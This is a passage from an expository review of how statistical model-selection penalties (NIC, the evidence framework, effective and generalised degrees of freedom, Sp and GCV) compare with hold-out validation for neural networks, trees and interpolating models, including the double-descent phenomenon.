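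This was good evidence that the correct penalty can differ from p and can be estimated from curvature, at least in a tiny network of the right form. In practice, the analyst must also estimate the noise variance and invert a p-by-p matrix, which has 100 million entries for a network with 10,000 weights. Moody's test sets also reused the training inputs, so the formula estimates fixed-input error. He described this as a proxy for error on newly drawn inputs, whose distribution is usually unknown.

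### MacKay's evidence framework

David MacKay published a Bayesian alternative in 1992. He treated weight decay as a prior distribution that favours small weights, and scored each network by its evidence, the probability of the training outcomes averaged over that prior. A very flexible network's prior is spread over many possible functions, so any particular set of outcomes has a lower probability. The evidence therefore penalises flexibility without an explicit parameter count.

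BIC approximates a similar average, but it drops every term that stays constant as n grows. MacKay kept the terms that involve the prior and the curvature around the fitted weights. He could also choose λ by maximising the evidence, which produces the same sum of κⱼ/(κⱼ + λ) as Moody's linear approximation, and he interpreted this sum as the number of parameters that the data determine well. Weight decay adds λ to every eigenvalue, so the matrix in this approximation is invertible even when some directions are flat.

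The framework used all the data for fitting, which was attractive when data were scarce. MacKay still compared the evidence with test error. In an example with a simulated robot arm, the two agreed poorly at first, and he took this as a sign that the prior was wrong. They agreed better once he allowed a different strength of weight decay for each group of weights. The example supports the method, but also shows that how the evidence ranks models depends on the prior, and that held-out data can help reveal a bad prior.

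### The Network Information Criterion

Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, extended AIC to any smooth loss function, with or without weight decay, and to networks that cannot reproduce the true function. Their criterion is

NIC = average training loss + (1/n) trace(GQ⁻¹)

where G and Q are the counterparts of C and H in Takeuchi's criterion, computed for the chosen loss at the fitted weights. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and there is no weight decay, NIC is Takeuchi's criterion divided by 2n. The paper derives the criterion mathematically and does not test it on data.

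Murata and colleagues warned that NIC can compare two networks only if one contains the other, as when the larger network has extra hidden units. In *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari had already given an example of two networks it cannot compare, a multilayer network and a radial-basis network, whose hidden units respond to the distance from a central point. When neither network contains the other, the chance variation in their training losses does not cancel, as with AIC and non-nested models. If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, its average over 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the penalty for ten extra weights is only about 0.01.

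This restriction is a weaker argument for held-out data than it may seem, because a validation set of 1,000 examples would have the same chance variation of 0.03. A validation set does avoid the risk of using a wrong penalty, and it lets the analyst calculate the standard error of the difference directly.

A more serious objection concerns surplus hidden units. In 1993, Katsuyuki Hagiwara and two colleagues pointed out that G and Q become degenerate when two hidden units have the same incoming weights or when an outgoing weight is zero. The trace is then undefined. Murata and colleagues replied that they expected the limit of the trace at such a point to remain valid.

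Taking the limit does not work in general, as the one-unit network shows. If the model is correct and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, G equals Q wherever a and b are non-zero, so the trace is 2. The limit is then 2 as well, although the correct count for pure noise is about 1.5. In the two-unit network, the limit is 6 and the correct count is at least 12. In both cases the limit is just the raw parameter count. NIC is thus least reliable when a network has more hidden units than it needs, which is the situation it was meant to detect.

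### Penalties against hold-out selection

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) made the most direct early comparison of the two approaches in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. They used a problem simple enough that a program could find the model with the lowest training error at every level of complexity. Each input was a number between 0 and 1. The true label alternated between two classes across 100 equal intervals, and the experimenters reversed a random 20% of the training labels. The task was to choose d, the number of times the fitted label could switch.

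They compared three methods. Guaranteed risk minimisation, from Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning, adds a penalty based on how far training error could stray from prediction error. With e for the training error, their version minimised

e + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + en/d))

Minimum description length selects the model that gives the shortest combined code for itself and its errors. The third method was a single split that held out 10% of the data for validation.

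No method was best at every sample size. With fewer than about 1,000 examples, minimum description length had the lowest error, even though it was fitting every noisy label. At 500 examples it chose about 200 switches, while guaranteed risk minimisation chose about 40. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, guaranteed risk minimisation had the lowest error, and minimum description length was still fitting the noise. With more examples than that, these two penalties and hold-out selection all performed similarly. Hold-out selection was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the better penalty and did much better than the worse one.

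When Kearns and colleagues halved the penalty in guaranteed risk minimisation, the method improved on small samples but overfitted larger ones. They got similar results when they replaced d with an "effective dimension" equal to a constant fraction of d. These results are evidence against scaling the parameter count by a constant factor, but they do not rule out an effective number of parameters like Moody's, which changes with the data and the fitted model.

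They also proved a general guarantee for hold-out selection. If a fraction γ of the n examples is held out, then with high probability the chosen model's error is at most that of any other selection method using (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(log n/(γn)). The only condition is that the complexity chosen by the other method grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The guarantee is weak if prediction error drops suddenly between (1 − γ)n and n examples, because training on the held-out data would then have greatly reduced the error.

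No such guarantee is possible for penalties that depend only on the training error and d/n. Kearns and colleagues constructed two problems for which any such penalty must fail on at least one:

- In the first problem, the true label never changes and all the variation is noise. The training error falls steadily as d rises, but the best choice is d = 0.
- In the second problem, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of n/2 binary inputs equal 1. No model that omits any of these inputs can beat chance, so the training error stays high until d reaches n/2, where both errors drop to zero.

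To succeed on the second problem, a penalty must be light enough to allow a very large model even though the training error does not fall at intermediate sizes. The same penalty will choose far too large a model on the first problem, where the training error does fall at those sizes. A validation set distinguishes the two problems because it measures each model's error directly.

The experiments did not include AIC or Cp, but the theorem covers Cp with a fixed noise variance. When outcomes and predictions are all 0 or 1, squared error equals the error rate, so Cp depends only on that rate and p/n. Kearns and colleagues acknowledged that the second problem is unusual and that both problems have to be adjusted to the sample size. The theorem shows that no penalty of this kind is safe for every problem, but it does not show how often such penalties fail on ordinary data.

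### Large datasets and shared benchmarks

The papers from 1989 to 1997 give technical reasons for distrusting the penalties. Researchers had no accepted measure of a network's complexity, their training methods did not maximise the likelihood, and surplus hidden units invalidated the formulas. Statisticians had no agreed alternative. Even in the early 2000s, *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* reported no consensus on the best method for finite samples, including for linear models.

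Larger datasets probably encouraged the use of validation error by making it more precise, though this is an inference. Holding out a fifth of Moody's 50 observations would have left ten for validation. An accuracy of 75% measured on ten examples has a standard error of 14 percentage points, which is too large to compare similar networks reliably. On the 50,000 validation images of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, the standard error is 0.2 points, and those images are less than 4% of the labelled data outside the test set. A single split also avoids the repeated fits of cross-validation, which matters more for a network that takes days to train than for a regression.

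Shared benchmarks further reduced the work of measuring held-out error. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits released in the 1990s, came with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also had standard splits. The organisers collected the labels once, and every research group could then report its error on the same test images. Researchers could even compare a neural network with a decision tree this way.

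Benchmarks probably made validation error standard, but they cannot have started the practice, since Morgan and Bourlard were already using held-out speech to decide when to stop training in 1989. How much benchmarks mattered relative to the failures of the penalties is harder to tell, because both pushed researchers toward validation error. One indication is that speech researchers, who had tens of thousands of labelled frames, adopted held-out stopping early, while Moody developed his penalty on a problem with 50 observations.

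### Where the criteria are still in use

Information criteria remain common for models with few parameters, and some researchers still apply them to neural networks. Goswami and Mondal (2026), in *An Exponential-Polynomial Divergence-based Robust Information Criterion for Linear Panel Data Models*, derive a criterion related to AIC that limits the influence of outliers. They apply it to linear models of repeated measurements and to neural-network prediction, and report more stable selection than with likelihood-based criteria when some of the data are corrupted. Their theory assumes that the average curvature matrix approaches a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. A network with surplus hidden units violates that assumption, so the theory is best justified for networks small enough that the data determine every weight.

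In *A Novel Multi-view Mixture Model Framework for Longitudinal Clustering*, Jia, Selby and colleagues (2026) also rejected AIC and BIC, although only part of their model is a neural network. The model groups patients with a rare autoimmune disease by their characteristics at diagnosis and by later changes in their kidney function, and uses a network with two hidden layers to describe each group's typical course. They reasoned that many network parameters add little to the model's real complexity, so the AIC and BIC penalties would be too heavy for choosing the number of groups.

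They used the log-likelihood from five-fold cross-validation instead. In two simulations with 1,000 patients each, it selected the correct number of groups, two of each kind in one and three of each kind in the other. They gave no AIC or BIC scores for these simulations, so the results do not show that either would have chosen worse. AIC would have been hard to justify even without the networks, because a mixture model with more groups than the data require is itself singular.

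## Replacing the parameter count with effective degrees of freedom

Moody's effective number of parameters is one of several attempts to repair the penalty by replacing p. By the optimism theorem, the correct penalty for squared error at fixed inputs depends on the summed covariance between the outcomes and their own fitted values, which is pσ² for least squares with p parameters. Dividing any method's summed covariance by σ² therefore gives the number of least-squares parameters that would produce the same optimism. Statisticians call this number the effective degrees of freedom:

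df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The optimism is then 2σ²df/n, and Cp becomes RSS/σ̂² − n + 2df. In hypothesis testing, "degrees of freedom" has a different meaning and describes the distribution of a test statistic (*Degrees of Freedom*, 2023). The definition used here applies even to methods without parameters, but the covariance in it can depend on the unknown true function, so the analyst needs a formula for df or a way to estimate it.

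### Trace formulas for linear smoothers

In a linear smoother, each fitted value is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs. If S is the matrix of weights, then ŷ = Sy. With uncorrelated noise, Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) is σ²Sᵢᵢ, just as for least squares, so df is the trace of S.

Ridge regression minimises RSS plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Its weights are S = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and the trace works out to

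df = Σ dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

Here the dⱼ are the singular values of X, which measure how much the inputs vary in each of p perpendicular directions. The sum is the same as Moody's linear approximation. The next table shows its value for four coefficients.

| Squared singular value | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
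| 0.1 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Total df | 4 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

At λ = 1, the model has four coefficients but only 2.49 degrees of freedom.

Mallows's 1973 paper already used this sum in place of the parameter count. He left the intercept unshrunk, so his criterion for ridge regression was RSS/σ̂² − n + 2 plus twice that sum. He applied it to the ten-variable data of Gorman and Toman. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard had recommended a λ between 0.2 and 0.3 for these data, but Mallows's plot pointed to a value nearer 0.02. He also showed that with four or more orthogonal inputs, choosing λ by this criterion gives a lower expected error than full least squares, whatever the true coefficients.

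Shrinkage reduces the effective degrees of freedom but also adds bias, so it can increase prediction error. In *Information criteria as statistical complexity measures for AI models*, Rahmouni (2026) fitted a polynomial with 16 coefficients to 75 simulated observations. Ridge regression reduced the effective degrees of freedom to 5.06 but raised the root-mean-square error on new data from 0.44 to 0.70. AIC, computed with the effective degrees of freedom, correctly favoured the unpenalised fit, which had the lower value (116.8, against 156.6 for ridge).

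For k-nearest-neighbour prediction, each training outcome has a weight of 1/k in its own fitted value, so df is n/k. With 100 observations, df is 20 for k = 5 and 100 for k = 1, where the fit reproduces every outcome. These formulas assume that the analyst chose λ or k in advance. Tibshirani and Rosset showed that if the analyst instead searches for the value with the lowest score, that score is too optimistic.

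The trace formula also fails if the weights depend on the outcomes. Boosting builds a prediction in many small steps, and in a common version each step adjusts the coefficient of the variable that best fits the current residuals. The final fit is still a matrix times y, but the matrix itself depends on the outcomes. Hastie (2008), in a comment on the article *Boosting Algorithms*, compared the trace with the exact degrees of freedom in two examples. The trace was always too low, by a wide margin in both examples.

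### Stein's formula and the lasso

Charles Stein published a more general formula in 1981. If the noise is normal and the fitted values change continuously with the outcomes, without jumps, then

df = E[Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

The formula follows from integration by parts. A normal density φ with mean μ and variance σ² satisfies (y − μ)φ(y) = −σ²φ′(y), so the average of (y − μ)f(y) equals σ² times the average slope of f. An analyst can compute the sum of slopes from a single data set, and it is an unbiased estimate of df.

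The best-known application is the lasso, which minimises half of RSS plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects variables. Its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of non-zero coefficients. Tibshirani's statement of the theorem assumes that the inputs and λ are fixed, the noise is normal with constant variance, and the input columns are in general position, which roughly means they have no coincidental exact relationships. A similar result holds without the last assumption.

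This is surprising because the lasso uses the outcomes to choose its variables, which should add to the optimism. The case of orthogonal inputs shows why the count still works. With such inputs, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount in absolute value. A coefficient that stays nonzero changes one-for-one with its least-squares estimate, so its slope is 1, while a coefficient set to zero has a slope of 0. The slopes therefore sum to the number of nonzero coefficients, which means that shrinkage lowers the covariance by exactly as much as the search for variables raises it.

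### The cost of searching for a subset

Best-subset selection fits the chosen variables by least squares, without shrinkage, so nothing offsets the search. With orthogonal inputs and a fixed penalty per variable, it keeps each coefficient whose estimate exceeds a threshold of t standard errors. At the threshold, the fitted coefficient jumps from 0 to t, and Stein's formula does not cover jumps. Tibshirani derived the extra term. If μⱼ is the true coefficient in standard errors and φ is now the standard normal density, then

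df = expected number kept + t Σ [φ(t − μⱼ) + φ(t + μⱼ)]

Tibshirani calls the second term the search degrees of freedom. At Cp's threshold of √2, a useless variable contributes 0.157 to the first term and 0.415 to the second. With 100 useless variables, the minimum-Cp rule therefore keeps about 16 but uses 57 degrees of freedom.

The number of degrees of freedom the search adds depends on the true coefficients as well as the number of candidates. With 100 useless variables, the search adds the most, about 48, when the rule keeps 32 variables on average, for a total of about 80. If ten of the 100 variables have effects of eight standard errors, the search adds almost none when the rule keeps about ten, because it picks the same ten every time. If the rule keeps only five on average, the search adds more than 30, because many different sets of five fit almost equally well.

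Analysts sometimes use the lasso to choose variables and then refit their coefficients by least squares. Refitting removes the shrinkage, so the degrees of freedom no longer equal the expected number of selected variables. With orthogonal inputs, the refitted model has the same degrees of freedom as best-subset selection with the same expected number of variables. In Tibshirani's simulations with correlated inputs, searching with the lasso usually added fewer degrees of freedom than best-subset search.

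Using the number of selected variables as the penalty biases the choice of model size. Reiss, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Resampling-based information criteria for best-subset regression*, point out that there is only one smallest model and one full model, so neither involves a search. The search makes every size in between look better than it should, which puts the smallest model at a disadvantage. They repeat the search in each fold of a cross-validation, find the number of parameters that would give a model chosen in advance the same held-out error, and use that number in AICc. The corrected number is generally at least p.

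Decision trees have a similar problem because fitting one involves a search for each split. In Rahmouni's example, a tree with eight leaves had the lowest AIC, 103.4, when he counted each leaf as a parameter. Its error on new data was 0.55, worse than the polynomial's 0.44. The tree's AIC would have exceeded the polynomial's if he had counted about 15 parameters instead of 8, and searching for seven splits could plausibly use that many degrees of freedom.

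Some criteria explicitly penalize searching over many candidate terms. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* proposes a penalty of log(n₀/α) per parameter, where n₀ is the number of candidate terms and α is the accepted probability of selecting too many. In tests on systems such as predator–prey equations, it was better than both AIC and cross-validation at finding the exact model and at prediction. A penalty can therefore work better than held-out error when a small true model is among the candidates, but this one still requires well-defined terms that can be counted.

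### Generalised degrees of freedom

In 1998, Jianming Ye proposed a measure for methods that have no convenient formula. Let μᵢ be the true mean of outcome i. Ye's generalised degrees of freedom (GDF) are

GDF = Σ ∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂μᵢ

Stein's formula uses the average slope of the fitted values, while Ye's uses the slope of their average. Averaging over the noise smooths out any jumps, so with normal noise GDF equals df even for best-subset selection. The analyst can estimate it with any program that fits the model:

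1. Add a small random number to every outcome.
2. Refit the model, including any search for variables, and record the fitted values.
3. Repeat many times with new random numbers.
4. For each observation, regress its fitted values on its perturbed outcomes. The slope estimates how closely the fit follows that outcome.
5. Add up the n slopes.

More refits make the estimate of the degrees of freedom more precise. For least squares with 100 observations, 20 parameters and equal leverages, 100 refits would estimate the 20 degrees of freedom with a standard error of about 0.6. One round of ten-fold cross-validation takes only 10 refits and estimates the prediction error directly.

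GDF can be much smaller than a model's apparent size. Elder (2020), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, applied it to bagging, which fits decision trees to resampled data and averages their predictions. In a problem with two inputs, an ensemble of several bagged trees had a lower GDF than one of its trees. The ensemble has more splits, but averaging makes its predictions less sensitive to any single outcome.

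### When the number stops behaving like a count

Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, showed that, despite the name, degrees of freedom can fall as a model grows and can exceed the number of parameters available. In their simplest example, two outcomes each have a true mean of A and a noise variance of 1. The model must predict zero for one of them, so least squares keeps the larger outcome and sets the other prediction to zero. A model free to fit both outcomes has two degrees of freedom. The restricted model has about 1 + 0.56A, and a simulation with A = 10,000 gave about 5,630.

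The number is so large because the two outcomes are nearly tied. A small change in the noise can switch one prediction from zero to about 10,000 and the other from about 10,000 to zero.

Janson and colleagues also found the problem in a more ordinary regression with 50 observations and 15 variables. Best-subset selection used more than 15 degrees of freedom at several subset sizes, although the full model uses exactly 15. They tried a few randomly generated data sets before finding one where the effect was substantial, so the example does not show how common it is. They also proved that degrees of freedom can grow without bound whenever the set of allowed fits is non-convex, as it is in subset selection, meaning that it omits some points lying between two allowed fits. Ridge regression and the lasso have convex sets of allowed fits, and their degrees of freedom cannot exceed the number of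 dimensions when the analyst fixes a limit on the size of their coefficients, though loosening that limit can reduce the degrees of freedom.

These examples are good reasons not to read df as the size of a model, but they do not make it the wrong penalty. When A is 10,000 in the two-outcome example, the restricted model's total error on new outcomes exceeds its training error by about 11,300 on average. This gap is twice df, as the theorem requires. It is large relative to the noise variance of 1 but is only about 0.01% of the model's total error of about 100 million. Janson and colleagues accept that df measures optimism by definition, but object to treating it as a measure of complexity.

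A more practical difficulty is that df depends on the true means, while the analyst has only one set of outcomes. If A is 10, the restricted model has 6.6 degrees of freedom. An analyst could estimate this by Ye's method, using perturbations with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimate would be about 24 if the two observed outcomes were equal, but about 1 if they differed by 1.4, one standard deviation of their difference. The estimates average about 6.5 over many data sets, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Larger perturbations would make the estimate steadier but bias it downwards.

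### Early tests on machine-learning methods

Ecologists often choose models by AIC, but they could not compute it for methods such as random forests. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann (2017), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, tried to make this possible by using GDF as the parameter count. They tested five methods, including random forests, boosted trees and a neural network with seven hidden units, on two simulated data sets and on records of where sperm whales and red foxes occur.

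Generalized degrees of freedom (GDF) worked fairly well when the outcomes were normally distributed. It matched the known number of parameters in a linear model and hardly depended on the size of the perturbations. Yes-or-no outcomes can only be perturbed by flipping labels, and the result depended on how many were flipped at once. For the neural network, the estimate varied by a factor of two.

For random forests, GDF was close to zero. Hauenstein and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the fitting, which changed the predictions more than the perturbations did. Another possible cause is that the software they used can predict each observation using only the trees trained without it. Such predictions do not depend on the observation's own outcome, so their GDF would be zero.

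Stable estimates of the effective degrees of freedom for 250 observations took 25,000 model fits, compared with 1,000 for repeated ten-fold cross-validation. Hauenstein and colleagues argued that this removes the reason for using AIC, which is that it needs only one fit. If the parameter count requires many fits, the analyst might as well estimate the expected log-likelihood directly by cross-validation. Although their timings and software are dated, the argument still applies to any penalty that requires refitting the model, but not to ridge regression or the lasso, where formulas give the effective degrees of freedom from one fit.

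### Neural networks with binary outcomes

Zhou and Landsittel (2026) returned to the problem of flipped labels in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With 200 observations, they flipped 20 labels at a time, refitting the network each time, until they had flipped every label once. They repeated this 100 times, then regressed each observation's fitted probability on its label and added up the slopes.

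They compared GDF with an estimate based on Stone's link between AIC and cross-validation:

p̂ = training log-likelihood − cross-validated log-likelihood

At these settings, averaging p̂ over 100 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation took as much computation as GDF, because both required 1,000 refits.

In the first simulations, the labels were random and unrelated to the inputs, and 30% of them were ones. The next table gives some results for normally distributed inputs.

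| Inputs | Hidden units | Weights | GDF, decay 0.01 | p̂, decay 0.01 | GDF, decay 0.1 | p̂, decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 403.6 | 116.4 | 149.1 |

The number of weights does not reliably predict either measure. Stronger weight decay reduced the GDF of the 41-weight network from 39 to 7. The largest network had 101 weights but a GDF of 178. When both inputs were binary, the 41-weight network had a GDF of only 3.7 and a p̂ of 3.2, because two binary inputs have four combinations and the network could therefore make only four different predictions.

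GDF and p̂ were close for small or strongly regularised networks and far apart for large, weakly regularised ones. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that the two agree only when the fitted model describes the data adequately. In support, they generated labels from a network of the same form as the fitted one. With ten inputs, ten hidden units and a decay of 0.05, p̂ was 118 lower for these labels than for random ones, while GDF was 1 higher. They regard GDF as the more robust measure because it does not depend on the likelihood. GDF also varied much less, with a standard error of 1.0 for the largest network in the table, compared with 57.1 for p̂.

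But the two measures also estimate different things. Let q̂ᵢ be the fitted probability of a yes. The log-likelihood of observation i is yᵢ log(q̂ᵢ/(1 − q̂ᵢ)) + log(1 − q̂ᵢ). By the same algebra as in the optimism theorem, the expected gap between the training log-likelihood and the log-likelihood of new outcomes at the same inputs is

Σ Cov(yᵢ, log(q̂ᵢ/(1 − q̂ᵢ)))

This is the penalty that AIC needs, and it depends on the log-odds, whereas GDF depends on the probability. If flipping a label moves the fitted probability from 0.3 to 0.999, the probability changes by 0.7 but the log-odds change by 7.8. The two penalties are similar only when the fitted probabilities stay near the true ones, as they do in small or strongly regularised networks. A fitted probability can change by at most 1, so GDF cannot exceed the number of observations, which is 200 here, but the gap in log-likelihood has no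 upper limit. Unlike GDF, cross-validation also tests the network at new inputs.

The difference can change which model an analyst selects. Zhou and Landsittel also predicted low birth weight in 189 births. The next table uses their results for networks with two hidden units and a decay of 0.01. Loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the training loss plus GDF is half of AIC when GDF replaces the parameter count.

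| Predictors | Training loss | GDF | Training loss + GDF | Cross-validated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.4 | 1.0 | 118.4 | 117.3 |
| Three selected | 98.5 | 8.7 | 107.2 | 110.2 |
| All eight | 82.6 | 31.2 | 113.8 | 143.8 |

Both criteria prefer the network with three predictors, although Zhou and Landsittel had selected those predictors by cross-validated loss. The network with all eight predictors appears better than using no predictors when GDF is the penalty, but cross-validation shows that it predicts much worse. GDF's greater stability therefore helps little in choosing a model by log-likelihood.

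Using p̂ as the parameter count avoids this error, but it makes the penalty redundant. Substituting it into AIC gives

−2 log L + 2p̂ = −2 × cross-validated log-likelihood

The training log-likelihood cancels, leaving the cross-validation score as the criterion. Using p̂ therefore ranks the models the same way cross-validation does, and the analyst has already done all the refitting that a penalty was supposed to avoid.

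## Models that fit the training data exactly

Large neural networks and fully grown decision trees can reproduce every training outcome, including the noise. Such an interpolating model has zero training error, so its score on a penalised criterion is just the penalty. Interpolating models vary widely in how well they predict new outcomes, and some predict well, although statisticians long took a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign of severe overfitting. To choose among these models, an analyst needs a penalty that is larger for those that predict worse.

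### Minimum-norm least squares

Least squares is the simplest method that can interpolate. Once p reaches n, some choice of coefficients normally fits all n outcomes exactly. When p exceeds n, infinitely many choices do, so the analyst needs a rule for picking one. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge regression approaches this solution as its penalty λ shrinks to zero.

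Extra parameters can help even when a model fits the training data exactly. Suppose the only training observation has an outcome of 2 and k inputs, all equal to 1. To fit it exactly, the coefficients must add up to 2, and the minimum-norm solution makes each of them 2/k. At a new point whose inputs are each 1 or −1 at random, the prediction then has a standard deviation of 2/√k around zero, or 2 with one input and 0.2 with 100. If the training outcome was pure noise, the larger model adds less error to new predictions because it spreads the noise over many coefficients.

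Patil and colleagues fitted minimum-norm least squares to 100 observations with between 1 and 300 inputs. The true function was nonlinear, so extra inputs helped the linear model approximate it. Random-input error fell at first, rose to a peak around p = n and then fell again, and the best model had more parameters than observations. Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues made this pattern famous in 2019 under the name double descent. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) write in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that a 1989 paper by F. Vallet and two colleagues may have been the first to show it in minimum-norm regression.

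The peak occurs because only one solution interpolates when p equals n, and it usually has very large coefficients. Some combination of the inputs hardly varies in the training data, so it needs a huge coefficient to absorb its share of the noise. The size of the peak is easy to calculate when the outcomes are pure noise and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The expected random-input error is then

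σ²[1 + p/(n − p − 1)] if p < n − 1

σ²[1 + n/(p − n − 1)] if p > n + 1

With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the error is 1.06 for 6 inputs, 5.2 for 80, 6.3 for 120, 1.5 for 300 and 1.1 for 1,000.

### Why a fixed-input penalty cannot rank them

An interpolating model has ŷᵢ = yᵢ for every training observation, so the covariance between each outcome and its fitted value is σ². Its effective degrees of freedom are therefore n, and its fixed-input error is 2σ² by the optimism theorem.

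A model that fits the training data exactly has an RSS of 0 and n degrees of freedom, however many parameters it has and whatever it predicts between the training points. Mallows's Cp, which is RSS/σ̂² − n + 2df, therefore equals 0 − n + 2n = n for all such models. The minimum-norm models with 120 and 1,000 inputs get the same score, although their errors on new data are 6.3 and 1.1.

Curth and colleagues extend the argument to any loss function. All interpolating models make the same predictions at the training inputs, so they have the same loss on new outcomes there. Fixed-input error therefore cannot have a second descent. Curth and colleagues suggest this partly explains why statisticians, who mostly studied fixed inputs, had not reported double descent.

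The penalty is still correct for fixed-input error, but that error can be far from random-input error, which is the one that matters. Patil and colleagues point out that as n grows, an interpolating model's random-input error can approach σ², the lowest possible value, while its fixed-input error stays at 2σ².

### Optimism at new inputs

The two errors already differ for ordinary least squares with p below n. Suppose the model is correct and the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Γ. Given the training inputs, the prediction at a new point x₀ has variance σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀. Averaging over new points turns this into σ² trace[Γ(XᵀX)⁻¹]. For normal inputs, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over training sets is Γ⁻¹/(n − p − 1), so the variance averages σ²p/(n − p − 1). The expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n), as before. Subtracting it from the prediction error gives

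fixed-input optimism = σ² × 2p/n

random-input optimism = σ² × [p/n + p/(n − p − 1)]

With 100 observations, a noise variance of 1 and 6 parameters, the expected gap between prediction error and training error is 0.12 under the fixed-input formula and 0.125 under the random-input formula. With 80 parameters, the gaps are 1.6 and 5.0. The covariance of the inputs cancels out. Patil and colleagues add that in large samples the random-input formula also holds for many non-normal inputs, provided they are linear mixtures of independent variables.

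This difference can reverse the choice of model. Suppose an analyst with 100 observations compares a model with 6 inputs to one with 80 that contains the true function. The noise variance is 1, and the 74 inputs missing from the small model add another 2 to the variance of the outcome, independently of the first six. The expected errors are:

| Inputs | Fixed-input error | Random-input error |
|---|---|---|
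| 6 | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| 80 | 1.80 | 5.21 |

Cp with the correct noise variance estimates prediction error at the training inputs (the left-hand column), so it will usually select the large model, which predicts much worse at new inputs.

Statisticians had a criterion for the right-hand column before Mallows published his paper. The Sp criterion goes back to John Tukey in 1967, and Ronald Hocking and Mary Thompson studied it in the 1970s:

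Sp = RSS/(n − p) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

If the inputs and the outcome are jointly normal, the inputs that a model omits act exactly like additional noise. The first factor estimates this noise plus the real noise, and the second accounts for the error from estimating p coefficients. Sp is therefore an unbiased estimate of random-input error even for a model that omits important inputs, and it needs no noise estimate from a full model. It averages 3.19 and 5.21 in the example. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is nearly identical to Sp, but its second factor is n/(n − p).

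Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, studied Sp and GCV when the number of parameters in good models is comparable to the number of observations, n. He proved for normal data that both criteria select a nearly optimal model with high probability, even if the candidates outnumber the observations. This requires the logarithm of the number of candidates to be small compared with n(1 − r)³, where r is the ratio of parameters to observations, p/n, in the largest candidate.

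AIC has no such guarantee. Converted to the scale of squared error, it equals GCV multiplied by e^(2p/n) × (1 − p/n)². This factor is 0.996 when p is 6% of n and 0.20 when p is 80% of n, so AIC understates the larger model's error by a factor of five.

In one of Leeb's simulations, with 700 observations and 601 nested models, GCV was close to the true error at every model size. In another, with 1,300 observations, a stepwise search covered more than a million possible models. The model chosen by GCV was still close to the best, although GCV underestimated the error of the larger models because the search had favoured models with small residuals. AIC did slightly better than GCV in a third simulation, where the largest model was the best and a light penalty did no harm. Replacing the normal inputs with skewed or two-valued ones made no visible difference, but Leeb's inputs were always independent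 of one another. Breiman and Spector's results with long-tailed inputs suggest that other distributions can be harder.

Sp and the usual GCV formula require p to be below n, so they do not cover the second descent.

### Counting squared weights at new inputs

Curth and colleagues proposed a parameter count that does. Many methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes, Σ wᵢ(x₀)yᵢ. If the weights do not depend on the outcomes, noise gives this prediction a variance of σ² Σ wᵢ(x₀)². For least squares, the average of that variance over the training inputs is σ²p/n, so multiplying by n/σ² recovers p. Curth and colleagues apply the same scaling at new inputs:

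count = nW, where W is the average of Σ wᵢ(x₀)² over new inputs

A k-nearest-neighbour prediction puts a weight of 1/k on each of k outcomes, so W is 1/k and the count is n/k, the same as its classical degrees of freedom. At each training input, an interpolating linear smoother puts a weight of 1 on that observation's own outcome, so the count is n at the training inputs, but it can differ at new inputs.

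They used the count to re-examine three of Belkin's experiments, with 10,000 images of handwritten digits for training. In each experiment, the way of adding parameters had changed partway through:

- For decision trees, the number of leaves in a single tree increased to its maximum. After that, the model became an average of more and more full-sized trees.
- For boosting, the number of rounds increased until the training error was almost zero. After that, the model became an average of several boosted models.
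- For linear regression, the inputs were random features, here cosines of random combinations of the pixels. Once there were more features than observations, the fit became the minimum-norm solution.

The second descent began exactly where the method switched from adding leaves to adding trees. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves made the test error fall and then either rise or level off, whereas adding trees with the number of leaves fixed only lowered it. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by starting to average trees earlier. They also produced a second descent in models that never reached zero training error.

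The change is harder to see in the regression experiment because the analyst appears only to add features. Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm fit with p > n features gives the same predictions as least squares on n principal components, the combinations of features that vary in the training data. The number of coefficients fitted to the outcomes therefore stops growing at n. Further features only change the components, which are computed without the outcomes. When they alternated between adding components and adding surplus features, held-out error had several peaks.

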